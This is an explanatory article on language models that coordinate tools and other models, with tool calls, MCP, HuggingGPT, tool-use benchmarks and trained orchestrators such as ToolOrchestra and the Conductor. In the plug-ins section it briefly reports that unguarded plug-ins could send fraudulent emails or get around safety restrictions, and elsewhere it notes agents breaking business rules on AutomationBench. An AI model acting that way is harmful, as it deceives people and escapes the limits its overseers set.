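# Language models as coordinators of tools and specialised models, and as designers of new models

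## How a language model directs tools and other models

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the passage, and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

Since about 2022, engineers have used the text that language models produce to operate other software. A language model can write a search query, a line of code or a request to another neural network, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. A language model used this way is called an orchestrator. It splits a task, chooses which tools or models handle each part, and combines their results. The models and agents that receive parts of the task are its workers. Many are specialised models, which developers build or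 tune for one kind of job, such as finding objects in an image. People also use software to do machine learning, so an orchestrator can in principle choose a network design, prepare training data, start a training run and read the scores. This raises the question of whether AI can design and train new models without people.

### The tool call

A language model by itself can only "emit text", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published when the company first connected ChatGPT to outside services. The text may contain useful instructions, but something else has to follow them. The usual way to arrange this is a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and other software executes and answers.

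OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains the procedure with a weather service. The developer first writes a description of the tool. It has a name (get_weather), a sentence on its purpose, and a list of typed parameters: the location is a piece of text, and the units must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The developer's application sends this description to the model together with the user's question. If the question is about the weather in Paris, the model can reply with a request like this one instead of an answer:

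`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris", "units": "celsius"}}`

The model then stops generating, and the application reads the request, runs the weather code and sends back the result with an identifier that ties it to the call. The result becomes part of the model's context, the text it receives as input for its next prediction. The model then either writes the final answer or makes another call. A language model that runs in such a loop, where it acts, receives the result and chooses its next action, is called an agent.

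The model's only input is the text in its context. Tool descriptions take up space there, and developers pay for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than twenty tools at the start of a turn, and its newer models can search a larger catalogue and load a description only when they need it. Information also passes from one call to the next as text. For example, when a call creates a shopping basket, the result contains a basket number, which the model copies into the next call to add an item. The maintainers of a common standard for tool calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026) often prefer this to keeping a hidden record on the server, because the model can then pass the number from one tool to another.

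Errors reach the model by the same route. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out that standard in full. Under it, a tool that receives a departure date in the past should reply with an error that explains the problem, so that the model can correct the date and try again. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a different type of error, which the model is less likely to be able to fix. The application sits between the model and the tool, so it can also refuse a call. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

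### From a calculator to a shared protocol

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, proposed an early design with a set of "expert" modules and a router, a small neural network that sends each question to the module best able to answer it. That module might be a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a specialised language model. A question that fits no module goes to a general language model.

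Karpas and colleagues tested their approach on arithmetic, which language models of the time did badly. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. The researchers trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. The training data contained only one-digit sums, but the model then handled addition perfectly up to nine digits. The calculator cannot get a sum wrong, so every remaining error came from the inputs the model gave it. A model trained on questions with numerals ("58 plus 12") answered only 16 per cent correctly when the same kind of question spelled the numbers out in words. Tools far more complicated than a calculator are likewise of little use to a model that cannot fill in their parameters.

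The next step was to let the language model choose its own moments to call. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did this with almost no human examples. They had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text at many points, ran all the calls, and kept those that made the text easier to predict. The test uses the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the words that actually follow. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss when it sees no call, or sees the call without the result, whichever of the two is smaller. A call survives if

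L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Only the next five tokens count, and nearer ones weigh more, so a call has to stand right where its result is useful. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants, for instance, a calculator call belongs just before "29%". Schick and colleagues then trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls in place. When the finished model writes a call, the program pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. There were five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a translator and a calendar. In the tests the model could make at most one call per input, a limit that kept it from calling tools endlessly but also ruled out any chain of steps.

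OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT to a small group of users in March 2023. The model needed no new training for each service. A company wrote a description of its service, the application placed it in the model's context, and the model used the description to determine when to call the service. Twelve outside partners, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, supplied the first plug-ins, and OpenAI added a web browser and a tool for running Python code. OpenAI's testers found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. OpenAI expected open standards to follow, because every service would otherwise need a separate connection to every AI product.

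The standard that became widely used is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024. The owner of a tool or data source writes one "server", and any compatible AI application can connect to it. The application retrieves the server's list of tools, then sends calls and receives results in a fixed format. A year later Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By then there were more than 10,000 public servers, and Model Context Protocol (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million, four times the figure at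 the start of the year. Downloads show how widely developers have adopted the protocol, but they don't measure how well models use the tools behind it.

### One request through HuggingGPT

A language model can also call another neural network as a tool. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as the plug-ins, connected ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. ChatGPT could not process images or audio at that point, but Hugging Face had thousands of specialised models that could. The system covered 24 types of task in language, images, audio and video, and it handled each request in four stages. In one of the paper's examples, the system captions an image and then turns the caption into audio. Adding a translation gives a slightly longer request, such as "describe this photograph aloud in French".

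In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT receives the request, the list of permitted task types and a few worked examples. It returns a plan in a fixed format, which for this request would look as follows.

| Task | Type | Must wait for | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | image-to-text | nothing | the photograph |
| 1 | translation | task 0 | the text from task 0 |
| 2 | text-to-speech | task 1 | the text from task 1 |

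The caption does not exist yet, so the plan holds a placeholder where the caption will go.

The system next selects a model for each task. It takes the models of the right type from Hugging Face, ranks them by number of downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason. The shortlist keeps the prompt short, but it can leave out a model the task needs. For example, a popular text-to-speech model may produce only English speech, and ChatGPT can pick a French one only if it has enough downloads to make the list. The text-to-speech model that Shen and colleagues list as an example was trained on recordings of a single English speaker.

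In the execution stage, the program runs the captioning model on the photograph, replaces the first placeholder with the caption, runs the translator, and passes the French text to the voice model. Tasks that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, but here each task needs the previous one's output. In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives the whole record of the plan, models and outputs, and writes a reply that points the user to the audio file.

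Three human experts judged the system on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the coordinator, 91 per cent of the plans and 94 per cent of the chosen models could run, but the final result satisfied the request only 63 per cent of the time. Some plans and model choices could run but were still unsuitable, as the experts found only 78 per cent of the plans and 84 per cent of the model choices sensible. If those two judgements were independent, both would hold for about 66 per cent of requests, which is close to the observed success rate. Planning was the weaker of the two stages. On 46 harder requests, for which experts had written the correct plans, GPT-4 matched the experts' plans on 41 per cent of those that needed tasks in sequence and 58 per cent of those with branching tasks. These figures describe the models of 2023, but small failures at each stage add up with newer models too.

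### Workflows, routers and orchestrators that replan

Systems that connect models differ in who or what decides the order of the steps, and when. In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides beforehand, and no language model chooses the steps. For example, every photograph might go to a captioner, then a translator, then a voice model. This takes little computation and is predictable, but it fails when a user sends a photograph of a restaurant menu and wants to hear the dishes, because the workflow has no step for reading text in an image.

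A router decides once per request which module should get it. Karpas and colleagues built their system around a router, but the system could also send one module's output to another.

An orchestrator that replans chooses its next step after each result. After receiving the caption "a page of printed text", for example, it might drop the rest of its plan and call a model that reads text in images. HuggingGPT does not do this, because ChatGPT writes the entire plan before any model has run. Shen and colleagues compared their approach with AutoGPT and similar agents of early 2023, which chose one step at a time, and did not conclude that either approach was better. Planning step by step takes many more calls to the language model, and one bad prediction can send the agent into an endless loop. A single plan always ends, but its steps may be wrong.

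The tool-call loop of current products lets the model replan as it works, since it sees every result before it makes its next call. The loop also lets an agent start other agents. In the software framework *Orchestral AI*, a sub-agent is a tool that contains a language model with tools of its own. *Orchestral AI* (2026) explains that such a worker can read through many mostly irrelevant files and return only the part that matters, which leaves room in the context of the agent that called it. Workers can start further workers in the same way. *AOrchestra* (2026) completely separates coordinating a task from carrying it out. Its orchestrator has only two actions: Delegate, which creates a worker with the context and abilities that a subtask needs, and Finish, which returns the answer. Some researchers now train a model specifically to coordinate. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), a fairly small model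 with 8 billion weights directs tools and larger models.

### Making a new model

Building a language model also breaks down into steps, and software carries out most of each one.

1. Choose an architecture. This is the arrangement of layers and operations in the network, as distinct from its weights, the numbers that the network learns. Developers also set hyperparameters, which training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights).
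2. Gather data. Developers collect text or images, remove duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into a form that the network can take in.
3. Pretrain. The weights start out random. The training program shows the network a huge general dataset, measures its loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over and over. For large models this is usually the most expensive step.
4. Post-train. Further training on a smaller dataset, or with a reward for good answers, gives the model the skills and behaviour its developers want. Schick and colleagues did this when they took an existing model, GPT-J, and trained it on text with tool calls.
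5. Evaluate. Developers test the model on data that it did not see in training and compare it with a baseline, the existing model or method that it is meant to beat.

In practice, people go back and forth between these steps. A full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so they test ideas in proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs that help predict how well a design would work at full size.

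*AutoML-GPT* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) applies the HuggingGPT pattern to this kind of work. The user supplies a "data card", which describes a dataset and how to score results on it, and "model cards", which describe available models and their settings. The system combines these into a prompt for GPT-4, which proposes how to process the data, matches the task to one of the models, and suggests hyperparameters. GPT-4 also writes a predicted training log, which estimates the scores that a run with those settings would produce. Zhang and colleagues use this log to tune the settings "without training on real machines". The log is only a prediction, so it can be wrong in ways that a real run would expose at once.

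The researchers did train some models, and one experiment shows fairly clearly that nearly all of the benefit came from searches they had already run on similar data. They searched systematically for the best settings for an existing image model, a vision transformer, on several small image datasets, and recorded those settings on the cards. They then asked the system to recommend settings for a new dataset with ten kinds of image. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy with the recommended settings, against 80 per cent with settings picked at random. When GPT-4 had no records from the other datasets, its suggestion reached only 82 per cent. Random settings are also an easy baseline to beat, and a direct search on the new dataset would have been a harder comparison.

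The other demonstrations are weaker evidence. For a question-answering system from 2020, GPT-4 proposed nearly the same learning rate and training length as the system's creators had used, but it may have known those values from its training data. A model for a standard table of census records reached 86 per cent accuracy with GPT-4's settings, though Zhang and colleagues gave no baseline for comparison.

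AutoML-GPT mostly selected among existing parts, taking models from the user's cards and the best settings largely from earlier searches. A separate system with the same name, described in *AutoML-GPT* (Tsai, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), has a language model operate existing software libraries through conversation to prepare data and choose models. Prompt2Model, also from 2023, went further by having a language model write some of the training examples.

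Selecting a design means choosing from options that people have set in advance. Researchers call the full set of designs that a search can reach its search space. Ten independent choices with ten options each give ten billion designs, and the best may well be one that nobody has built, even though people supplied every component and every rule for combining them. To invent a design, a system has to come up with a component or rule that people did not supply, and the result has to work. The difference is easy to check for older search programs, because somebody listed the components and rules. A language model that writes its own training code has no such list, and a design that looks new may come from a paper in its training data.

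## Benchmarks of tool use

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model with tools can often reach the same result in several ways, so the rule has to define what counts as success. Designers do this by comparing the model's call with a correct one, checking what its calls changed in a simulated database, or running the tasks on working servers.

### Comparing a call with a reference call

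The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard mostly tests whether a model can turn a request into the right call. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example of its simplest type of question. The model receives one tool, which calculates binomial probabilities, and a request that involves 5 successes in 20 trials with a 60 per cent chance each. The reference call is:

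`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The scoring program breaks both calls into their parts before it compares them. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that differences in formatting or argument order therefore do not lower the score, but an argument of the wrong type does. The marking rules in *UniACE* (2026) require the tool's name to match exactly, including capitalisation. If a request needs several calls at once, their order does not matter. Some questions offer only irrelevant tools, and the right response is to call none of them.

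Comparing a model's tool call with a reference call takes little compute, because no tool has to run. By 2025, leading models could answer most questions that require a single call correctly. But the comparison is unreliable for longer tasks, where two different series of calls can both be right.

### Checking the final state

τ-bench, from the customer-service software company Sierra, scores the outcome instead. An agent talks to a simulated customer, played by a language model, and uses tools that change a shop's or an airline's database. A program then compares the database with the correct final version. In an example from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the status of an order has to end up as "refunded". An agent that promises the refund and never issues it fails.

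Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025. It added telephone support, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to guide them through some of the steps. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success rates at the time were 18 to 25 points lower when agents had to guide a customer than when they acted alone. *ToolOrchestra* later used τ²-bench to test its small orchestrator.

The telephone tasks are now nearly solved. The *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* results page, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, showed a top score of 99.1 per cent in late 2026. On his weblog, the developer Simon Willison had noted an earlier record of 93 per cent.

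The newest version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 and is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) describes its banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. Some tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that misses the right document cannot call the tool it needs. The average task needs about 19 documents and nine to ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but given the card's transaction history, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it, and freezing it leaves the database in the wrong state.

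GPT-5.2 had the best score at launch, 25.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the models the necessary documents, the best score was still only about 40 per cent, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. By late 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3 per cent.

Agents can lose more points for breaking rules than for leaving work unfinished. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, simulates common business applications and gives credit for the share of a task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a rule. GPT-5.5 scored 42.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 4 Neon has since reached 79.3 per cent on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. It completes 94 per cent of objectives if rule violations are ignored, so it loses about 15 points to broken rules and 6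 to unfinished work.

### Running tasks on working servers

Some newer benchmarks connect agents to working Model Context Protocol servers. An agent might have to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar and email an invitation, using one server for the calendar and another for the email. *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, by Malay, Nayak and colleagues, has 1,150 office tasks that run on such servers inside a closed test environment with 512 tools. Hidden database queries check the result, much as in τ-bench. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, at 51.1 per cent.

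Live servers pose another problem, because their data change. The cheapest flight today may not be the cheapest tomorrow, so a stored answer goes out of date. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the effects of an agent's actions, and developers can run it on their own servers. In July 2026 the strongest agents solved about half the tasks, and 31 per cent of the tasks were not solved by any model. Accuracy fell from 39 per cent on tasks with the shortest chains of calls to 13 per cent on those with the longest.

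On both the banking and the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, the top three models score just above 50 per cent, within about one point of each other. The remaining tasks may be hard for all current models in the same way, and some may have incorrect reference answers. For *τ³-Bench*, Sierra corrected expected actions in the older shop, airline and telephone tasks after outside audits, including one from Amazon.

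### Repeated attempts and long chains

A bank needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and an average success rate does not show whether it will. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent completes task i with probability pᵢ, its pass^k on the benchmark is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. Pass^k falls as k increases, whereas pass@k rises because it usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

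In Shi and colleagues' banking tests, the best pass^1 was 25.5 per cent and no pass^4 exceeded 13.4 per cent. If every task had a 25.5 per cent chance of success, pass^4 would be 0.255⁴, or about 0.4 per cent. The agents must therefore have been fairly reliable on some tasks and failed almost always on others.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would finish a 30-step task about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰). At 95 per cent per step, it would finish about 21 per cent of the time. To finish 90 per cent of the time, it would need to get each of the 30 steps right about 99.65 per cent of the time.

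This assumes that an error is final and that no step affects another. Checking and retrying change both. Imagine that the agent notices 90 per cent of its errors and tries each of those steps once more, again with a 98 per cent chance of success. The chance that a step still fails is

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0024

and all 30 steps now succeed about 93 per cent of the time. What happens at one point now depends on what the agent found out at another, so multiplying the original success rates no longer gives the right answer.

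Dependence between steps can also make things worse. A second attempt helps little if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the first, and Shi and colleagues found that some models committed too early to a guess about what the customer wanted. In Sierra's tests of voice agents, a misheard name or email address at the identity check caused everything after it to fail. Some errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

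### Planning in advance or step by step

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared planning everything in advance, as HuggingGPT did, with deciding step by step, using the same tasks and tools for both.

The researchers took 650 business procedures from Workato, a company that sells software for connecting other software. They made 3,220 variants, which differ in their inputs, follow different branches or make a tool fail. In the first approach, a model reads descriptions of the procedure and 64 tools, then writes a complete workflow, including branches and loops, without seeing the inputs. A program runs this workflow on every variant without calling the model again. In the second approach, the model sees the variant's input, makes one call, reads the result and decides what to do next.

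All the models' calls went to a simulator. When the researchers replayed correct calls, it reproduced the behaviour of the real services with about 98.5 per cent accuracy. The main score is the average of two parts. One measures how closely the calls match the original procedure, including their order. Order counts because a company may require an approval before a payment. The other measures whether the run made all the right changes and no wrong ones.

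All 31 models were more accurate when they worked step by step, averaging 46.4 per cent compared with 13.8 per cent otherwise. The table gives percentage scores for some of them. B stands for billions of weights, and "reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem in text before answering.

| Model | Plan in advance | Step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 36.5 | 36.3 |
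| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 30.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.2 | 45.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.9 | 46.6 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 6.2 | 32.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8.5 | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 7.4 | 39.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 40.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 51.8 | 66.9 | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 | 8.5 |

The gap did not consistently narrow as models got larger. In the Qwen2.5 family it was about as wide at 72 billion weights as at half a billion, and in the Gemma-3 family it grew with size. These older open-weight models are well behind today's best models, so the result is weak evidence of how more scale would affect those.

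Liu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between working step by step and planning in advance shrank by 79 per cent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 5. That figure is based on their main score, which gives a lot of partial credit. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 36 per cent step by step, although it fully completed only 12 per cent of the variants. When only runs with the right changes and the right final output are counted, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 55 per cent step by step and 32 per cent with a plan in advance, which is still a gap of 23 points. The gap has not narrowed in every recent model, as GLM-5.2's is wider than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

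Most of the plans failed before they could run. Across the 31 models, about 71 per cent of the runs with an advance plan produced nothing to score, compared with 0.5 per cent of the step-by-step runs. A typical broken workflow gave a tool the wrong type of argument or referred incorrectly to the output of an earlier step. Ordinary software can find such errors, and when a program checked each piece of the workflow as the model added it, scores rose by an average of ten points across six models, even though the models still saw no inputs or results.

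With advance plans, accuracy fell from 18.8 per cent on procedures of one or two calls to 8.3 per cent on those of six or more, whereas step by step it stayed between 45 and 47 per cent. Reading each result seems to keep errors from piling up, which fits the point about checking and retrying. The step-by-step approach used 15 to 35 times as many model calls, partly because one advance plan serves about five variants. It also generated 1.4 to 5.3 times as much text. A company that runs the same procedure thousands of times may well prefer a plan it can check once and reuse. Liu and colleagues note that in open-ended work it is often impossible to write the full plan beforehand. Machine-learning research is usually like that, because the result of one experiment affects the choice of the next.

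### What the tests leave out

In all these tests, someone has decided beforehand what result is correct, which limits how unclear a goal can be. Shi and colleagues' simulated bank customers can be vague and change their story. For example, one reports finding a card in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen all three cards. But the task's designer still knows which final state is correct. A manager who asks for "a better model" may not know which improvements matter until they see some results.

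Tools also fail in more ways than the tests cover. AgentOrch makes a tool fail in 264 of its variants, but only at points where the original procedure already has a way to handle errors. A faulty training script can finish normally and report a wrong score, so the agent gets no error message. Agents should also refuse impossible tasks, but at the launch of *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, the best model did so only 53.9 per cent of the time.

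Writing reference answers is hard even for routine office work. When Liu and colleagues first reviewed their task descriptions, they had to regenerate about 57 per cent of them, and only 38.5 per cent of the variants passed the first round of checks. A new research problem may have no reference answer at all. Nobody can supply the correct call for finding a better architecture, so evaluators have to train the proposed model and compare it with a baseline. Company records, such as OpenAI's figures on how often people intervene, cover such work, but they measure how much help the agents needed, not whether the research was right.

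## Experiments comparing coordinated models with a single model

An orchestrator can call models that are stronger than itself, and a team of models usually generates more text than one model working alone. If the team scores higher, the reason may be its strongest member or the extra computation rather than the coordination. To find out which, researchers have to keep the models being called or the amount of computation the same and change only how the models work together.

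### Training a small model to delegate

In *ToolOrchestra*, researchers at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong trained a small language model to decide when to call larger ones. They started with Qwen3-8B and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times, a formula scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, works in an ordinary tool-call loop of up to 50 turns. It can search the web, run Python code, and call either specialised models for programming and mathematics or general models such as GPT-5.

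The tool list describes what each of these models is good and bad at. Another language model wrote the descriptions after reading each model's work on ten sample tasks. The entry for Qwen3-32B, for example, lists mathematics as a strength and exact chemical names as a weakness. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the orchestrator could not always rely on the same tool.

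The reward for an attempt *a* depends first on whether it solves the task:

R(a) = 0 if the attempt fails

R(a) = Σₖ pₖ · mₖ(a) if it succeeds

The measured quantities, m, are the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for not), the cost in money, the time taken, and the number of calls to each tool. Cost and time are entered as negative numbers, so less is better. Each p is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects what the user cares about. Because the quantities have different units, the formula rescales each one across the attempts at the same task, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If every attempt has the same value, that quantity counts as 0.

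Suppose the model solves a task twice, once for 10 cents and once for 30 cents, with the same time and tool calls. The user gives the outcome a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5. The rescaled cost term is 1 for the cheap attempt and 0 for the expensive one. The rescaled outcome term is 0 for both because both succeeded, so the rewards are 0.5 and 0. Training then subtracts the average reward (0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.25), which gives +1 and −1. As a result, training makes the expensive attempt less likely even though it was correct.

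If a third attempt fails after spending 20 cents, the outcomes now differ, so each success earns a full point for being correct. The rewards become 1.5, 1 and 0, or about +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34 after the same adjustment. The formula therefore mostly trains the model to be correct on tasks it sometimes fails and to spend less on tasks it always solves.

The tool weights let a user influence which tools are chosen. In one example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, so local search and two models that the company can host itself get a weight of 1. A successful attempt then scores higher the more often it calls these tools, which could encourage needless calls if the user gives no weight to cost.

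The researchers tested the model on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic subjects, FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-bench has the customer-service tasks described earlier. "Basic tools" in the table are search, code and the functions that a task supplies. The cost is an average over the first two benchmarks.

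| Model in charge | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost per task (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

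Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 by two points on Humanity's Last Exam, and on the other two tests it beat GPT-5 at about 30 per cent of the cost. But GPT-5 was one of its tools, and it called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task. Most of the score came from access to such models. Without any training, Qwen3-8B went from 4.7 to 30.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam because it could pass questions to them. Training it to become Orchestrator-8B added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. This gain is the fairest measure of the method, since the starting model and tools were the same. With a different set of models to call, which excluded GPT-5, Orchestrator-8B's score fell to 22.0 per cent, still higher than that of any other model tested with that set.

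GPT-5 did much worse with the other models as tools than with only the basic tools. It handed most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker version of itself. In a pilot study on 300 questions, the researchers told untrained orchestrators to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 delegated to GPT-5-mini or to another copy of itself in 98 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5, the strongest model available, in 73 per cent. Orchestrator-8B's 16-point lead over GPT-5 with the same tools is therefore largely due to GPT-5's poor delegation, and GPT-5 with basic tools is the stronger baseline. Even that comparison is uncertain on τ²-bench, where OpenAI had reported 84.2 per cent for GPT-5, above Orchestrator-8B's 80.2, but the researchers could reproduce only 77.7.

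### Learning to write instructions and plans

Orchestrator-8B selects its next call after each result. The Conductor, a model with 7 billion weights from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes a short workflow in advance, including the instructions for each worker. In an example from *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), the user wants a program that counts certain sections of a list. The Conductor assigns one model to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python. It also sets which earlier answers each worker can read, so the second model receives the algorithm. Workflows have at most five steps and average about three.

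The Conductor's reward is 1 if the final answer is correct, 0.5 if the workflow can run but the answer is wrong, and 0 if the program cannot read the workflow. It has no term for cost. Training used only 960 problems and two graphics processors. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion weights, which learned to pick the same workers as the larger one but scored lower on programming problems. They attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions.

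When every worker could reason at length, the Conductor beat the best individual worker on all seven tests, though often by little. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, it scored 93.3 per cent against GPT-5's 90.8, a lead of less than one problem. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its lead was 2.7 percentage points.

A second experiment limited each worker to short answers and minimal reasoning. Across AIME, the science questions and a set of programming tasks, the Conductor then averaged 61.9 per cent and the best single worker 52.3. With full reasoning, the gap on the same three tests shrinks from 9.6 points to about 4.3. A single model can evidently get much of what the team adds under brief reasoning by reasoning for longer. Some of the gain seems to come from combining different models, since the Conductor also beat workers that revised their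 own answers up to five times. That comparison used the kinds of question the Conductor had trained on.

The Conductor can also name itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier workflow and the resulting answer, and either returns that answer or writes a new workflow. This raised the programming score from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, about three more tasks out of 148, and required less than twice as many calls. GPT-5 had done unexpectedly badly on these tasks, and the Conductor moved work to Claude and Gemini in the second round. The average over the three tests rose by only about one point.

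E³-Orch, from Monash University (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *E3-ORCH*), falls between planning everything in advance and deciding one call at a time. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans its subtasks, runs the independent ones in parallel, and uses the results to choose the next goal. It has separate rewards for success, low cost and well-formed plans. A plan earns the third reward only if it has every required field, names workers that exist, contains no circular dependencies and runs to completion. This reward addresses a problem seen in the AgentOrch experiments, where most of the advance plans failed before they could run. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, giving invalid plans a negative reward and checking individual choices by changing one part of a plan, such as a worker's role, and running it again.

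Success is harder to reward fairly, because a good early decision can still end in a wrong answer. E³-Orch goes back to a decision, keeps everything before it, and tries alternatives from that point. If k of the n continuations succeed, the reward is the probability that the decision is truly better than one with no successes in n tries. One success in one try gives a reward of about 0.83, and four in four give about 0.996, so a lucky result counts for less than a consistent one. Replacing this measure with a plain success rate lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by at most 1.7 points, but the workers generated 24 to 82 per cent more text. The efficiency figures count only the workers' output, not the orchestrator's.

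### The same budget for one model

A debate among five agents over three rounds takes about fifteen model calls. A single model could use those calls to answer the question fifteen times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) made this comparison for 123 cases, drawn from nine published studies, in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the team did no better than self-consistency.

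One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, allows the effect of voting to be separated from the effect of debate. A single answer was correct 67.0 per cent of the time. A majority vote over the answers that five agents gave independently, before debating, was correct 74.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy after the debate was 71.5 per cent. Voting over five answers therefore added about 7.6 points, and the debate then reduced accuracy by about 3.1 points.

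Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74 per cent of cases. These figures describe only the nine studies, not the whole field. Six of the nine were designed as sceptical tests of teams, and the only one that compared results across a full range of budgets found a small advantage for teams.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade each other in both directions. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If those probabilities stay the same, accuracy moves towards

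a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy approaches 75 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66 per cent after one round, but a group that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78 per cent, so the same kind of debate can help weak models and harm strong ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model, five debating agents all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when the five answered independently.

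Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general argument for the single model. Let C be everything in its context, and let M be the notes that agents in a team pass to each other. The notes come from C, so they cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I(Y; M) is the amount by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about Y. A model with the full context could always write the same notes itself and then use them as the team would. The proof assumes that a model uses its context perfectly, but real models miss relevant facts in long or cluttered text, so a team that filters the material can outperform a single model. The proof also does not cover workers that find new documents, because their reports contain information that was never in C.

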